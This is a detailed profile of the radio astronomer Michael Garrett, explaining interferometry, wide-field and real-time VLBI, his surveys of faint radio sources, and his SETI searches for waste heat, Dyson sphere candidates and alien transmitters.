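# Michael Garrett: his career in radio astronomy, his search for alien technology and his writing on AI

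## Training and posts, from Glasgow to Jodrell Bank

Michael Garrett (born 1964) is a Scottish radio astronomer. He directed two research institutes in the Netherlands, JIVE and ASTRON, and from 2016 the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics at the University of Manchester, where he still holds the Sir Bernard Lovell Chair of Astrophysics. He spent much of his career on ways of combining telescopes that are far apart to get a sharper view of stars, gas and galaxies from the radio waves they emit.

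People outside astronomy tend to know Garrett for his later interest in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. SETI researchers look for technosignatures, observable signs of technology such as a narrowband radio signal or the waste heat of huge structures. Nobody has found one, and astronomers call this the Great Silence. One possible explanation is a Great Filter, a barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a lasting, spacefaring civilisation. In a 2024 paper, Garrett proposed that the filter might be artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human intelligence.

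All three institutes he led work with interferometers, and his posts are hard to follow without some idea of what an interferometer does.

### Why radio astronomers link telescopes

An interferometer combines the signals of two or more radio telescopes to show detail as fine as a single dish as wide as the distance between them would. Astronomers need interferometers because radio waves are long. Every telescope blurs a point of light into a small patch whose angular width, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the telescope. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a thousandth of a millimetre, so even a modest mirror gives a sharp picture. A radio wave of 18 centimetres is some 360,000 times longer, so a dish as wide as that mirror would give a picture blurred that many times more.

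The Lovell Telescope at Jodrell Bank, south of Manchester, has a dish 76 metres across. It was completed in 1957, in time to track Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, according to ABC News' *Future of the UK's renowned Lovell radio telescope is in question* (2026). At a wavelength of 18 centimetres, the telescope blurs together everything within a patch of sky about 8 arcminutes wide, a quarter of the width of the full Moon. This figure comes from dividing the wavelength by the dish's diameter, which gives about 0.0024 radians. A bigger dish would help only a little, since the largest steerable dishes are about 100 metres across.

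Two separate telescopes can overcome the limit. A wave from a distant source reaches one slightly before the other, and the extra distance it travels depends on the direction it came from. A computer called a correlator multiplies the two signals together. The product is large when crest meets crest and drops when crest meets trough. If a source roughly overhead shifts by a tiny angle, the extra distance changes by about the baseline (the separation of the telescopes) times that angle. Once that change reaches one wavelength, the product has gone through a full cycle. The pair can therefore distinguish directions that differ by roughly the wavelength divided by the baseline. The same rule applies to a single dish, with its width in place of the baseline.

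With telescopes 8,000 kilometres apart, the smallest angle they can resolve at a wavelength of 18 centimetres is 0.18/8,000,000 radians, or about 5 thousandths of an arcsecond. This is about the width of a pound coin seen from 1,000 kilometres away, and about 100,000 times finer than the Lovell Telescope can resolve alone.

The rule is only approximate. The overview of e-MERLIN, the British network of radio telescopes that Manchester operates from Jodrell Bank, lists a longest baseline of 217 kilometres and a resolution of 40 thousandths of an arcsecond at 5 gigahertz (a wavelength of 6 centimetres), comparable to that of the Hubble Space Telescope. Dividing the wavelength by the baseline gives 57 thousandths. The exact figure depends on how much weight astronomers give to the longest baselines when they make the image.

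A single pair of telescopes measures only how much structure a source has on one scale and along one direction, which is not enough to make an image. Seven telescopes form 21 pairs, and as the Earth turns, each pair changes orientation relative to the sky and samples other scales and directions. After some hours, software can reconstruct an image from these measurements, although gaps remain. Another limitation matters for everything Garrett later did with the technique. An array 8,000 kilometres wide collects only the radio waves that land on its dishes. It can show very fine detail in bright, compact sources, but it can miss faint or spread-out ones altogether.

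Very long baseline interferometry (VLBI) combines telescopes hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. Traditionally, each station recorded its signal on tape or disk, with time marks from its own atomic clock, and shipped the recording to a correlator, which lined it up with the others. European observatories carry out VLBI together as the European VLBI Network. According to Jodrell Bank, joining that network to MERLIN, the forerunner of e-MERLIN, gave images about ten times finer than MERLIN alone.

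### From Glasgow to Dwingeloo

In *Science or just fiction* (2026), an interview with the University of Manchester magazine Magnify, Garrett traces his interest in the subject to *Star Trek* and a thin book by Carl Sagan. He took a first-class degree in astronomy at the University of Glasgow (1982 to 1986), then moved to Manchester for a doctorate in radio astronomy, which he finished in 1990. Dennis Walsh supervised his thesis, which Garrett's university profile lists as "A Study of the Gravitational Lens 0957+561".

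A gravitational lens is a galaxy, or a group of them, whose gravity bends the light of something behind it. In 0957+561, that light comes from a quasar, the brilliant core of a remote galaxy, and reaches the Earth along two routes, so the quasar appears twice. Walsh had led the team that identified the system in 1979, the first gravitational lens found. The two images are about 6 arcseconds apart, about one-eightieth of the smallest separation the Lovell Telescope can resolve on its own at a wavelength of 18 centimetres, so radio astronomers needed an interferometer to study them.

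Garrett held a series of junior posts over the next six years. According to *Michael Garrett*, an entry by the Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, he was Starlink manager at Jodrell Bank from 1990 to 1992, a postdoctoral researcher at Manchester from 1992 to 1994, and a temporary lecturer there in 1995 and 1996. Starlink was then a computing service that British astronomers shared, unrelated to the satellite network. *Mike Garrett*, a short biography from the bluedot festival, also mentions a postdoctoral post at the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy in Bonn at some point between 1990 and 1994. The academy's entry omits Bonn, but the two accounts are probably compatible if his stay there was short.

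In 1996 Garrett joined the Joint Institute for VLBI in Europe (JIVE) in Dwingeloo, the Netherlands. JIVE runs the correlator for the European VLBI Network and helps astronomers to use it. He began as assistant to the director and in 1998 became head of the group that supports the network. He was director from 2003 to 2007, during which time the staff doubled from 20 to 40. For his time at JIVE, the Royal Society's *Professor Mike Garrett FRS* credits him with the technique of wide-field VLBI, which images many sources across a large patch of sky, and the spread of e-VLBI, in which telescopes send their data over fast networks to be combined in real time.

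### ASTRON, LOFAR and the Square Kilometre Array

On 1 February 2007 he became General and Scientific Director of ASTRON, the Netherlands Institute for Radio Astronomy. The same year he became a visiting professor at Leiden University, whose page *Michael Garrett* lists him as special professor of radio techniques in astronomy. ASTRON's large project at the time was LOFAR, the Low-Frequency Array. According to the Royal Society, he was responsible for its final design, construction and operation.

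LOFAR observes at wavelengths of metres, where dishes are impractical. At 2 metres, a dish would have to be about 840 metres wide to match the 8-arcminute resolution of the Lovell Telescope at 18 centimetres. ASTRON's engineers instead laid out thousands of simple antennas on the ground, in groups called stations. Each antenna is cheap, has no moving parts, and picks up waves from most of the sky at once. Electronics and software do the pointing.

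If two antennas are 30 metres apart and a source is 30 degrees from overhead, in line with the pair, a wave from the source reaches the nearer antenna first. It then travels another 15 metres to reach the second, which takes 50 billionths of a second. If the station delays the first signal by exactly that long and adds the two, waves from the source's direction reinforce each other, while waves from most other directions partly cancel. With many antennas the cancellation is much more thorough, and the station behaves like a dish aimed at the source. The operators can aim it elsewhere by changing the delays, without moving the antennas. Because digital signals are easy to copy, a station can also apply several sets of delays at once and look in several directions together.

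A central computer then treats each station as one telescope in an interferometer. Most of LOFAR's stations are in the Netherlands, with others across Europe. By the usual rule, stations 1,000 kilometres apart can resolve about 0.4 arcseconds at a wavelength of 2 metres. The design needs a lot of computing, because LOFAR has to digitise, delay and combine an enormous number of signals that a dish would focus with a curved metal surface.

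It is difficult to say how much of this was Garrett's own work. ASTRON had planned LOFAR for years before he came, so he deserves credit chiefly for getting it finished and running. The University of Manchester's *Outstanding Manchester scientist elected as Fellow of the Royal Society* (2024) describes his part in nearly the same words as the Royal Society, which suggests a shared text, so it adds little independent evidence.

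The Royal Society calls Garrett "instrumental in finalising the original design concept" for the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a pair of very large radio telescopes now under construction in South Africa and Australia, but it doesn't specify which choices were his. Garrett told Astronomy (2026) that the first idea was a telescope with enough collecting area to detect neutral hydrogen at redshift 1. Neutral hydrogen gives off a faint radio signal at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. By the time the signal reaches us from redshift 1, it has travelled for nearly eight billion years, and the expansion of the universe has stretched its wavelength to 42 centimetres.

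Detecting a signal so weak depends on the area that collects the waves, and long baselines don't help. The Square Kilometre Array is named for that area, which is roughly 220 times the opening of the Lovell Telescope's dish (about 4,500 square metres). Banks (2026) reports in *Jessica Dempsey takes up post as head of the Square Kilometre Array* that the design under construction has 197 dishes and 131,072 antennas. The antennas are fixed and work on the same principle as LOFAR's.

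### Manchester, and who is director now

ASTRON (2016) announced on 1 February 2016 that its director, Garrett, had accepted an offer from Manchester. He started there that September as director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics and the first holder of the Lovell chair, named after the physicist who founded Jodrell Bank.

The centre is part of the university's physics department and has staff on the main campus and at the observatory. In its advertisement for the next director, *Professor & Director of Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics* (2025), the University of Manchester counted around 30 academic staff, 50 postdoctoral researchers and 60 postgraduate students, and called the centre one of the largest academic astronomy groups in Europe. The director is responsible for the centre and the observatory, sets strategy for astronomy across the university, and leads the managers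 in charge of research, engineering and relations with the SKA, whose headquarters are on the Jodrell Bank site. The director also plays a large part in public engagement.

The job includes responsibility for e-MERLIN, which the centre runs for the whole country. Optical fibre links its seven telescopes, including the Lovell. According to e-MERLIN (2026), some 2,900 astronomers in more than 30 countries have registered to use it, and about half of the European VLBI Network's observations use it. Garrett had previously spent eleven years at JIVE serving that network.

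Garrett's honours include an IBM Faculty Award in 2013, fellowship of the Royal Astronomical Society in 2017 and election to the Academia Europaea in 2021. In May 2024 the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, made him a Fellow, one of more than 90 people it chose that year. In a comment for the University of Manchester, he said the election reflected the growth of SETI over the past decade as well as the standing of astrophysics in Manchester. The Royal Society's account of his career, though, is mostly about telescopes and technique. By the time of his election he also chaired the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics.

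Garrett is no longer director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, although many pages still list him as director. The University of Manchester advertised the post in March 2025, for a renewable three-year term starting in January 2026. In March 2026 Magnify introduced him as the centre's former director. The centre's staff list, *People*, names Keith Grainge, a professor of astrophysics, as director and gives Garrett only the Lovell chair. The list must date from after January 2026, because it includes Philippa Browning, who retired at the end of that month, among the emeritus professors. In June 2026 the university's *Beyond Disclosure Day* also used only the Lovell title.

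However, Astronomy called Garrett director in its May 2026 issue, and so does the University of Manchester's *Academic staff*. But *Academic staff* also includes Sir Francis Graham-Smith, who died in June 2025, so it is weak evidence of who holds a post now. The handover itself is more certain than its date. The announcements in the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics' *News* run to November 2026 and don't include Grainge's appointment, so the best guess is January 2026, the date in the advertisement.

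Grainge's centre now faces the loss of most of its observing. On 27 July 2026 the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), part of the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), announced that it would end its funding for e-MERLIN, worth £2.8 million a year, when the current contract expires on 31 March 2028. The university owns the Lovell Telescope, but the same contract supports its scientific work. e-MERLIN warned that without other money, all astronomical observing with the telescopes it supports would stop on 1 April 2028. UKRI blamed rising energy and staff costs, exchange rates and a wider portfolio. UKRI's *Factsheet* adds that STFC has given priority to the SKA, to which Britain is contributing £327 million between 2021 and 2030. e-MERLIN replies that the SKA cannot replace it, because e-MERLIN's longer baselines already give images five times sharper than the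 SKA's will be. On 1 September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament "There must be a way to save Jodrell Bank" and promised to find it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), in *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?*, doubted that this meant restoring e-MERLIN's grant, and pointed out that if STFC's total budget stays the same, rescuing one project means cutting another. On 10 September a government whip, Baroness Ramsey of Wall Heath, told the House of Lords that the funding would still end in March 2028, according to Hansard's *Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge* (2026) reported that the university was looking for new sources of income in early October. On 27 October The Week's *The fight to save Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2026) reported that leading scientists were still calling on the government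 to cancel the cuts.

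## Observing distant galaxies with linked telescopes

Garrett's reputation among radio astronomers rests largely on his work on wide-field VLBI and e-VLBI, and on his use of wide-field VLBI to study faint radio sources in distant galaxies. Around 2000, deep radio images showed many of these sources. Some of the galaxies were forming stars quickly, while others had an active galactic nucleus (AGN), a giant black hole whose surroundings shine as gas falls towards it. VLBI can tell the two apart, but astronomers normally used it on one source at a time.

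### Wide-field VLBI

A 25-metre dish observing at 1.4 gigahertz receives waves from a patch of sky about half a degree wide, the width of the full Moon. An ordinary VLBI image from such dishes covers a few arcseconds, because the correlator loses most of the patch when it averages the data.

The correlator delays the signals so that waves from one chosen point, the centre of the field, line up. For a source at a small angle from the centre, a path difference remains, equal to roughly the baseline times the angle. The number of wavelengths that fit into this distance depends on the frequency, so it changes from one edge of a frequency channel to the other. If it changes by a whole wavelength, averaging over the channel mixes crests with troughs, and the source blurs and fades. That happens at an angle of about

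usable field ≈ resolution × (observing frequency / channel width).

At 1.6 gigahertz and a resolution of 0.005 arcseconds, a 16-megahertz channel gives 0.005 × 100, or 0.5 arcseconds, and a 0.5-megahertz channel gives 0.005 × 3,200, or 16 arcseconds.

Averaging over time has a similar effect, because the Earth's rotation keeps changing the path difference. At the same resolution, averaging over 2 seconds limits the field to about 34 arcseconds. These figures are rough but close to those in a recent test. Herbé-George, McKean and colleagues (2024), in *Synoptic Wide-field EVN–e-MERLIN Public Survey (SWEEPS)*, used 0.25-megahertz channels and 2-second averages at a slightly finer resolution. They put the radius at which a source loses 10% of its brightness at 20 arcseconds for the channel width and 17 for the time averaging, compared with about 25 for both under the rule.

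The remedy is to use narrow frequency channels and short averaging times, then make small images wherever a lower-resolution telescope has already found a source. Doubling the width of the field means halving both the channel width and the averaging time, which quadruples the amount of data. For a 2002 survey described in *Deep VLBI Imaging of Faint Radio Sources in the NOAO Boötes Field*, Garrett, Wrobel and Morganti kept 120 gigabytes, when a typical observation produced about 5. They estimated that the analysis took a hundred times the usual computing power and storage. According to *The Deepest and Widest VLBI Survey yet*, most VLBI astronomers routinely averaged their data too heavily to make the files manageable, and were left with "postage stamp" images.

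Garrett can fairly be called a pioneer of wide-field VLBI for his early surveys, but many people developed the technique that astronomers use today. He was first author of the 1999 paper, written with Porcas, Pedlar, Muxlow and Garrington, that his later surveys cite for the technique, and he led the first deep surveys that used it. Others made it practical. In 2011 Adam Deller and colleagues described a correlator that works internally in very fine channels, shifts the centre to each known source in turn, and only then averages, which produces many small data sets instead of one huge one. Middelberg, Deller and colleagues (2010), in *Wide-field VLBA Observations of the Chandra Deep Field South*, were also early to survey a deep field in this way, without Garrett. He was a co-author of a 2016 method, led by Jack Radcliffe, that uses several sources in the field together to correct the data.

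### e-VLBI

In e-VLBI, a computer at each telescope sends time-stamped data through a national research network to GÉANT, which connects the national networks across Europe. From there the data go to the correlator at JIVE, which combines them as they arrive.

European tests began in September 2002, first with small files and then with data stored on disk at the correlator. In spring 2004 the telescopes at Westerbork, Onsala and Jodrell Bank sent data straight to JIVE at 32 megabits per second, producing the European network's first real-time image, according to *e-VLBI... a Wide-field Imaging Instrument with milliarcsecond Resolution & microJy Sensitivity*. That was an eighth of the 256 megabits per second recorded in Garrett's 2002 survey. Because noise falls with the square root of the data rate, the same telescopes would have had nearly three times less noise at the survey's rate.

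Astronomers wanted e-VLBI above all for sources that flare and fade. When data was shipped on disks, they often learned what such a source had done too late to observe it again. Real-time results let them choose the next observation while the source was still changing. The European network began regular real-time sessions in 2006 and published its first rapid report and journal papers from them in 2007. *Transient science with the e-EVN* (2016) gives equal credit to open access and flexible scheduling, since a fast correlator is little use if nobody can get telescope time at short notice. Ordinary observations also benefited. *The Future of the European VLBI Network* (2009) points out that staff can see and fix a fault at once, whereas with recorded data they might find it only after the observation was over.

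Garrett's own part is harder to isolate. He directed JIVE when the first real-time image was made, and he co-wrote *From truck to optical fibre* with eight colleagues at the institute, including Arpad Szomoru, the first author, and Steve Parsley, who had led earlier e-VLBI work that the paper cites. The demonstration also relied on the Mark 5 disk recorders that Alan Whitney had described in 2003, and on engineers at the telescopes and the research networks. Garrett probably contributed more as the institute's leader than as an engineer. The Royal Society credits him with the spread of e-VLBI, which describes that role better than "pioneer" would.

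By 2020 the network's real-time capacity was 2 gigabits per second, and *VLBI20-30* (2020) proposed raising it to 4 and then 8. In June 2024, nine telescopes, from Britain to South Africa, observed at 2 gigabits per second for two hours. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) reports these observations, which followed up a search for alien technology.

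### How brightness temperature reveals a black hole

To decide whether a faint source is an AGN, Garrett relied on brightness temperature, a measure of how concentrated its radio emission is. It is the temperature that a perfectly black object of the same apparent size would need to look equally bright at that frequency. The actual gas need not be that hot. Herbé-George and colleagues give the formula as

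T = 1.22 × 10¹² × (1 + z) × S / (ν² × a × b) kelvin,

where z is the redshift, S the brightness in janskys (the standard unit for radio sources), ν the frequency in gigahertz, and a and b the long and short diameters of the source in thousandths of an arcsecond.

The source they found, at redshift 0.52, had a core with a flux density of 2.84 millijanskys, measuring about 4.2 by 3.3 thousandths of an arcsecond. At 1.66 gigahertz, this gives a brightness temperature of 136 million kelvin. If the same emission came from a region one arcsecond wide, as it might in a galaxy full of young stars, the brightness temperature would be about 1,900 kelvin.

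There is a limit to how bright the radio emission from star formation can be for its apparent size, a measure called brightness temperature. The emission comes from hot gas around young stars and from the remnants of exploded stars. These sources are spread through a galaxy, and the hot gas absorbs some of the radio waves passing through it. James Condon calculated in 1992 that star-forming galaxies should have brightness temperatures below about 100,000 kelvin at frequencies above 1 gigahertz. The limit varies with frequency. *The Quasar Feedback Survey* (2026) uses about 40,000 kelvin at 6 gigahertz, while *The sub-arcsecond ILT view of the Boötes Deep Field* (2026) uses around a million kelvin at 144 megahertz. A single young supernova can be very compact too, but Garrett, Wrobel and Morganti judged that one would be too faint to detect at these distances.

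A source above the ceiling almost certainly contains an AGN, but *The Quasar Feedback Survey* stresses that a source below it may contain one too. The black hole may be weak and sit inside a bright burst of star formation, or its jets may be so spread out that their surface brightness is low.

### The Hubble Deep Field

In November 1999 Garrett and his collaborators pointed seven telescopes of the European VLBI Network at the Hubble Deep Field, a small patch of sky that the Hubble Space Telescope had photographed in a very long exposure. *AGN and starbursts at high redshift* describes 32 hours of observing at 1.6 gigahertz, with 0.125-megahertz channels and 1-second averages. The brightest radio source in the field was only 1.6 millijanskys. The team imaged five known sources, plus an empty spot to check that the method didn't produce false ones.

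They clearly detected two of the five. One was an elliptical galaxy at redshift 1.01 with the radio structure of a classic AGN. The other was a dusty galaxy at redshift 4.42, whose radio waves had travelled for more than 12 billion years. Other astronomers had suspected that it held both a black hole and a burst of star formation. Its core was less than 26 thousandths of an arcsecond wide, which implied a brightness temperature above 100,000 kelvin. Most of its radio emission therefore probably came from the black hole. A third source appeared at four times the noise level, which was too weak to count as a detection on its own, but it lay within 20 thousandths of an arcsecond of a known position. A later observation confirmed it.

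### The link between infrared and radio

Garrett could study star formation directly in the same patch of sky. In nearby star-forming galaxies, far-infrared and radio brightness rise together over a 100,000-fold range in luminosity. This is because massive stars heat dust, which glows in the infrared, and when they explode, they leave behind fast electrons that emit radio waves. If the relation also holds in distant galaxies, radio telescopes can measure star formation that dust hides from optical telescopes.

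There were reasons to doubt it. Electrons also lose energy to the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which was denser in the past by a factor of (1 + z)⁴. At redshift 1.3 that is 28 times, so distant galaxies might be unusually weak in radio. In 2002 Garrett, in *The FIR/Radio correlation of high redshift galaxies in the HDF-N*, examined 20 galaxies with known redshifts that both the Westerbork radio telescope and the Infrared Space Observatory had detected. He compared the two kinds of light with a standard ratio,

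q = log₁₀[(S₁₀₀ + 2.6 × S₆₀) / (3 × S₁.₄)],

where S₁₀₀ and S₆₀ are the infrared brightnesses at 100 and 60 thousandths of a millimetre, and S₁.₄ is the radio brightness at 1.4 gigahertz. Apart from clear outliers, the galaxies clustered around q = 2.0, close to the 2.3 of nearby ones, with no sign of a break out to redshift 1.3. The AGN at redshift 4.42 stood well apart.

The main weakness was in the infrared figures. The observatory had measured these galaxies only at 15 micrometres, so Garrett estimated their emission at longer wavelengths by assuming that every galaxy had the spectrum of the nearby starburst M82. When he used Arp 220 instead, q rose from 2.0 to 2.3, which doubled the estimated ratio. The selection could also have excluded galaxies with unusually weak radio emission, because a galaxy had to be bright enough in both bands to enter the sample. The paper is good early evidence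 that the relation holds at these distances, but it couldn't have revealed a modest change.

Garrett also suggested that the relation could separate distant AGN from star-forming galaxies, since the AGN would stand out as too bright in radio. His next surveys of faint sources showed that this was only partly true.

### Two larger surveys

The Boötes survey, published in 2005, combined the Very Long Baseline Array, a set of ten American dishes, with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope. The observers spent 20 hours on an area slightly larger than the full Moon, looking for 61 sources already seen in a Westerbork image. The largest images contained about 400,000 separate resolution elements, so noise alone could easily look like a source. With ideal noise, a threshold of five times the noise level would produce a false peak in about one such image in nine. Garrett, Wrobel and Morganti chose a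 threshold of six times the noise level, which would reduce the rate to about one in 2,500.

They detected nine sources, all with brightness temperatures above 100,000 kelvin. They found 6 of the 21 sources brighter than one millijansky (29%), but only 3 of the 40 fainter ones (8%). This supported the view that most faint radio sources are star-forming galaxies. They called the rate for faint sources "disappointing" and treated it as a lower limit on the share with AGN. At the centre of the field, where the survey was most sensitive, a source that filled one resolution element needed a brightness temperature of about 340,000 kelvin to pass the detection threshold. The survey could therefore detect hardly anything there except AGN, and it missed any AGN whose core was too faint.

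In February 2004 a larger team observed the Hubble Deep Field and its surroundings again, using 16 telescopes in Europe and the United States for 36 hours. Seungyoup Chi, a doctoral student, led the analysis but died in the final year of his studies. *Deep, wide-field, global VLBI observations of the Hubble Deep Field North* (Chi, Barthel and Garrett, 2013) reports the results. The 675 gigabytes of data made up one of the largest VLBI data sets processed up to that time. Of 92 known radio sources in the area, 48 were bright enough to detect if their emission was compact. The team detected 12, all AGN. Two had no detectable X-rays even in a very long exposure, so an X-ray survey would have missed them.

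Chi and colleagues' VLBI observations did not detect eight of the 18 AGN and AGN candidates that an earlier, less sharp survey had identified in the area. Seven were too faint. The eighth was fairly bright, at 5 millijanskys, but its emission was too spread out. Infrared comparisons can miss AGN too, since four of the twelve on their list were not unusually bright in radio for their infrared light. Two of the twelve, at redshifts of about 0.86 and 0.96, had been in Garrett's 2002 sample, where only the AGN at redshift 4.42 was singled out.

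Chi and colleagues conclude that about 25% of star-forming galaxies contain faint AGN, which is a broader claim than their data support. They found AGN in a quarter of the radio sources they could have detected, and galaxies bright enough in radio to be in that sample are more likely than most to contain one.

### What wide-field surveys reach now

Later surveys have gone deeper than Garrett's. In *Peering into the heart of darkness with VLBA*, Saikia, Wrzosek and colleagues (2025) targeted 106 sources in a field that the James Webb Space Telescope also observes. The table compares their survey with Garrett's and gives noise in microjanskys at the most sensitive part of the field.

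| Field | Year published | Sources searched | Detected | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble Deep Field | about 2001 | 5 | 2, plus 1 marginal | 33 |
| Boötes | 2005 | 61 | 9 | 9 |
| Hubble Deep Field and surroundings | 2013 | 92 (48 bright enough) | 12 | 7.3 |
| Webb time-domain field | 2025 | 106 | 12 | 3.3 |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams chose their targets differently and the newest survey observed at 4.8 gigahertz, while the others used 1.4 or 1.6. Of the deep surveys that Saikia and colleagues list, a 2017 survey of the COSMOS field led by Noelia Herrera Ruiz found the most sources, 468. Sensitivity has improved more slowly than Garrett hoped. In 2005 he and his co-authors expected new recorders and correlators to reduce the noise to about 1 microjansky. Saikia and colleagues are aiming for 1.3 with 500 hours of observing.

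LOFAR, which Garrett helped to complete at ASTRON, now covers far more sky than the 2013 survey, but at lower resolution. In *Pushing the frontiers of low-frequency radio astronomy* (2026), de Jong, Morabito and colleagues combined 200 hours of data from stations up to 1,980 kilometres apart. Their image is 2.5 degrees on a side and contains 30,965 sources. Its resolution is about 0.4 arcseconds, roughly ninety times coarser than the best in the 2013 survey. The processing took 750,000 processor-core hours. Even at that resolution, brightness temperature can reveal black holes. *The LOFAR Two-metre Sky Survey Deep Fields* (2025) reports AGN that were found this way and don't show up in optical spectra.

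Wide-field imaging is still unusual at full VLBI resolution. Garrett, Muxlow and colleagues predicted that detecting several sources at once would "soon be the 'rule' rather than the exception". A quarter of a century later, in *Latest developments in wide-field VLBI*, Radcliffe, McKean and colleagues (2025) put the share of VLBI observations that use the technique at under 5%. They want to make it the default by spreading the correlation over several computing centres. Herbé-George and colleagues have tested a related idea, reprocessing observations that other astronomers requested for a single target. They correlated one such observation again at 130 positions around a calibration source and found an AGN in the first source they examined. An earlier VLBI survey had missed it, probably because the survey searched a box 3.5 arcseconds wide and the core lay 7 arcseconds from the centre.

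## Searching for signs of alien technology

Garrett told Magnify that his father had introduced him to *Star Trek* and that the Carl Sagan book he read was *Other Worlds*. He spent most of his career as a conventional astrophysicist and returned to the question of life elsewhere only in the past decade or so. In 2015, while still director of ASTRON, he published a SETI paper that relied on the link between infrared and radio emission he had studied in distant galaxies in 2002.

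### Waste heat from whole galaxies

A civilisation that uses a lot of energy has to get rid of a lot of heat. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev described a "Type III" civilisation, one that can draw on the energy of all the stars in its galaxy. It might do so with Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround stars and absorb their light. These would warm up to perhaps 100 to 600 kelvin and glow in the mid-infrared. A galaxy full of them would be unusually bright at those wavelengths and unusually dim in visible light. Very dusty galaxies look similar, which makes it harder for SETI researchers to identify such a civilisation.

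Roger Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 objects observed by WISE, an American infrared satellite, and picked out 93 whose colours would fit a civilisation turning more than a quarter of its galaxy's starlight into waste heat. Garrett's *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) then used radio data to check whether the heat was natural. Waste heat would add infrared but not radio, so a galaxy with such a civilisation should emit far more infrared than expected from its radio emission.

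Garrett could compare mid-infrared and radio emission for 92 of the galaxies. The logarithm of the mid-infrared to radio ratio averaged 1.35, against 0.87 for 124 ordinary galaxies, so the sample had about three times the usual mid-infrared emission relative to its radio emission. But the galaxies' infrared and radio brightness still rose together, as they do in ordinary galaxies, which would be a strange coincidence if most of the heat were artificial. Nine galaxies had a ratio of more than 100. Astronomers had already studied three of these closely and could explain them by young stars or a black hole buried in dust. Garrett concluded that Type III civilisations are either very rare in the nearby universe or don't exist.

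Much of the support for that conclusion comes from Griffith's search, which had already narrowed 100,000 objects to 93. Garrett's test removed most of those. A civilisation using 5% of its galaxy's starlight would probably not have been among the 93.

In *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021), Chen and Garrett searched 16,367 sources from a LOFAR catalogue, all with redshifts below 0.2, for galaxies at least ten times brighter in the mid-infrared than their radio emission would predict. They found 21, of which 19 were already described in the literature as natural objects. Nine of the 21 were also extremely red, and four of those nine were unusually faint in visible light. Other astronomers had classified two of the four, one as an active galactic nucleus and one as a galaxy with strong emission lines. The other two had hardly been studied. Chen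 and Garrett thought dust might explain them, but recommended further observations.

The test works better for galaxies with little star formation. By their estimate, capturing about 1% of the starlight in such a galaxy could be enough to produce a tenfold excess. In a star-forming galaxy, dust already glows at the wavelength they used. Even if Dyson spheres captured all its starlight, the galaxy might not stand out, because its mid-infrared brightness would rise by a factor of between 1.7 and 23, depending on the temperature of the spheres.

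### Dyson sphere candidates in the Milky Way

In 2024 Project Hephaistos, a search run by astronomers in Uppsala and elsewhere, announced seven possible Dyson spheres among about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). All seven candidates were M-dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and all were brighter than expected at wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres. The infrared data came from the WISE space telescope, which cannot separate objects less than 6 to 12 arcseconds apart. Garrett, his doctoral student Tongtian Ren and Andrew Siemion of Breakthrough Listen, a large SETI programme, searched existing radio surveys and found radio sources close to three of the stars, known as candidates A, B and G.

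They then observed G with e-MERLIN and the European VLBI Network. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* reports a radio source more than 5 arcseconds from the star. Its core has a brightness temperature above 100 million kelvin, which identifies it as an active galactic nucleus (AGN). The star had no detectable radio emission. The infrared emission is centred on the star at the two shorter WISE wavelengths but shifts several arcseconds towards the AGN at the two longer ones. The excess infrared emission was coming from a dusty background galaxy.

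This explains G convincingly but leaves the other candidates open. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the remaining six and three newer ones. They compared the centre of the infrared emission with each star's position, after correcting for the star's own motion, which for candidate A is about an arcsecond across the sky in 12 years. They also looked for faint neighbours in deeper images.

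Candidates B and C showed significant contamination. The evidence of contamination was suggestive for A and marginal for E, F, H and J. D and I showed no obvious contamination, but that doesn't make them strong candidates, because a galaxy almost exactly behind a star would not shift the infrared centre enough to measure. Andrew Blain had estimated in 2024 that dusty galaxies of the right kind are common enough to account for all seven original candidates by chance. Sharper infrared images of D and I would be a better test than more archive work.

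### Counting the other stars in the beam

Most SETI programmes look for radio signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source produces them. Breakthrough Listen searched 1,327 nearby targets with the Green Bank telescope in the United States and the Parkes telescope in Australia, and found no alien signal. In its standard procedure, the telescope points at a star for five minutes, then away from it, until it has scanned the star three times. A signal from the star should appear only in those three scans, while interference from a transmitter on Earth will often also appear when the telescope points away.

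A radio telescope pointed at one star also receives signals from everything else in its beam. In *Extending the Breakthrough Listen nearby star survey to other stellar objects*, Wlodarczyk-Sroka, Garrett and Siemion (2020) used distances from the Gaia satellite to count the other stars in the fields the survey had already observed. One field contained 45 stars besides its target. Including these additional stars increased the sample to 288,315 without new observations.

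SETI researchers use equivalent isotropic radiated power (EIRP) to describe which transmitters the telescopes would have detected. A transmitter's EIRP is the power that one radiating equally in all directions would need to look as bright from Earth. A transmitter that focuses its beam needs much less. The planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico transmitted about a million watts but concentrated them about ten million times, giving an EIRP of 10¹³ watts.

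The enlarged sample included 1,513 stars within 50 parsecs for which the survey would have detected a transmitter that powerful. Wlodarczyk-Sroka and colleagues concluded that fewer than one in 1,513 nearby stars, or 0.066%, have such a transmitter. An earlier analysis of 692 stars had put the limit at about 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from Breakthrough Listen's longer target list. Garrett's team added only 196 of the stars within 50 parsecs, and without them the limit would have been 0.076%.

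Dividing one by the sample size also gives a lenient limit. If 0.066% of stars had such a transmitter, a survey of 1,513 stars would still find none 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the limit would be about 0.2%.

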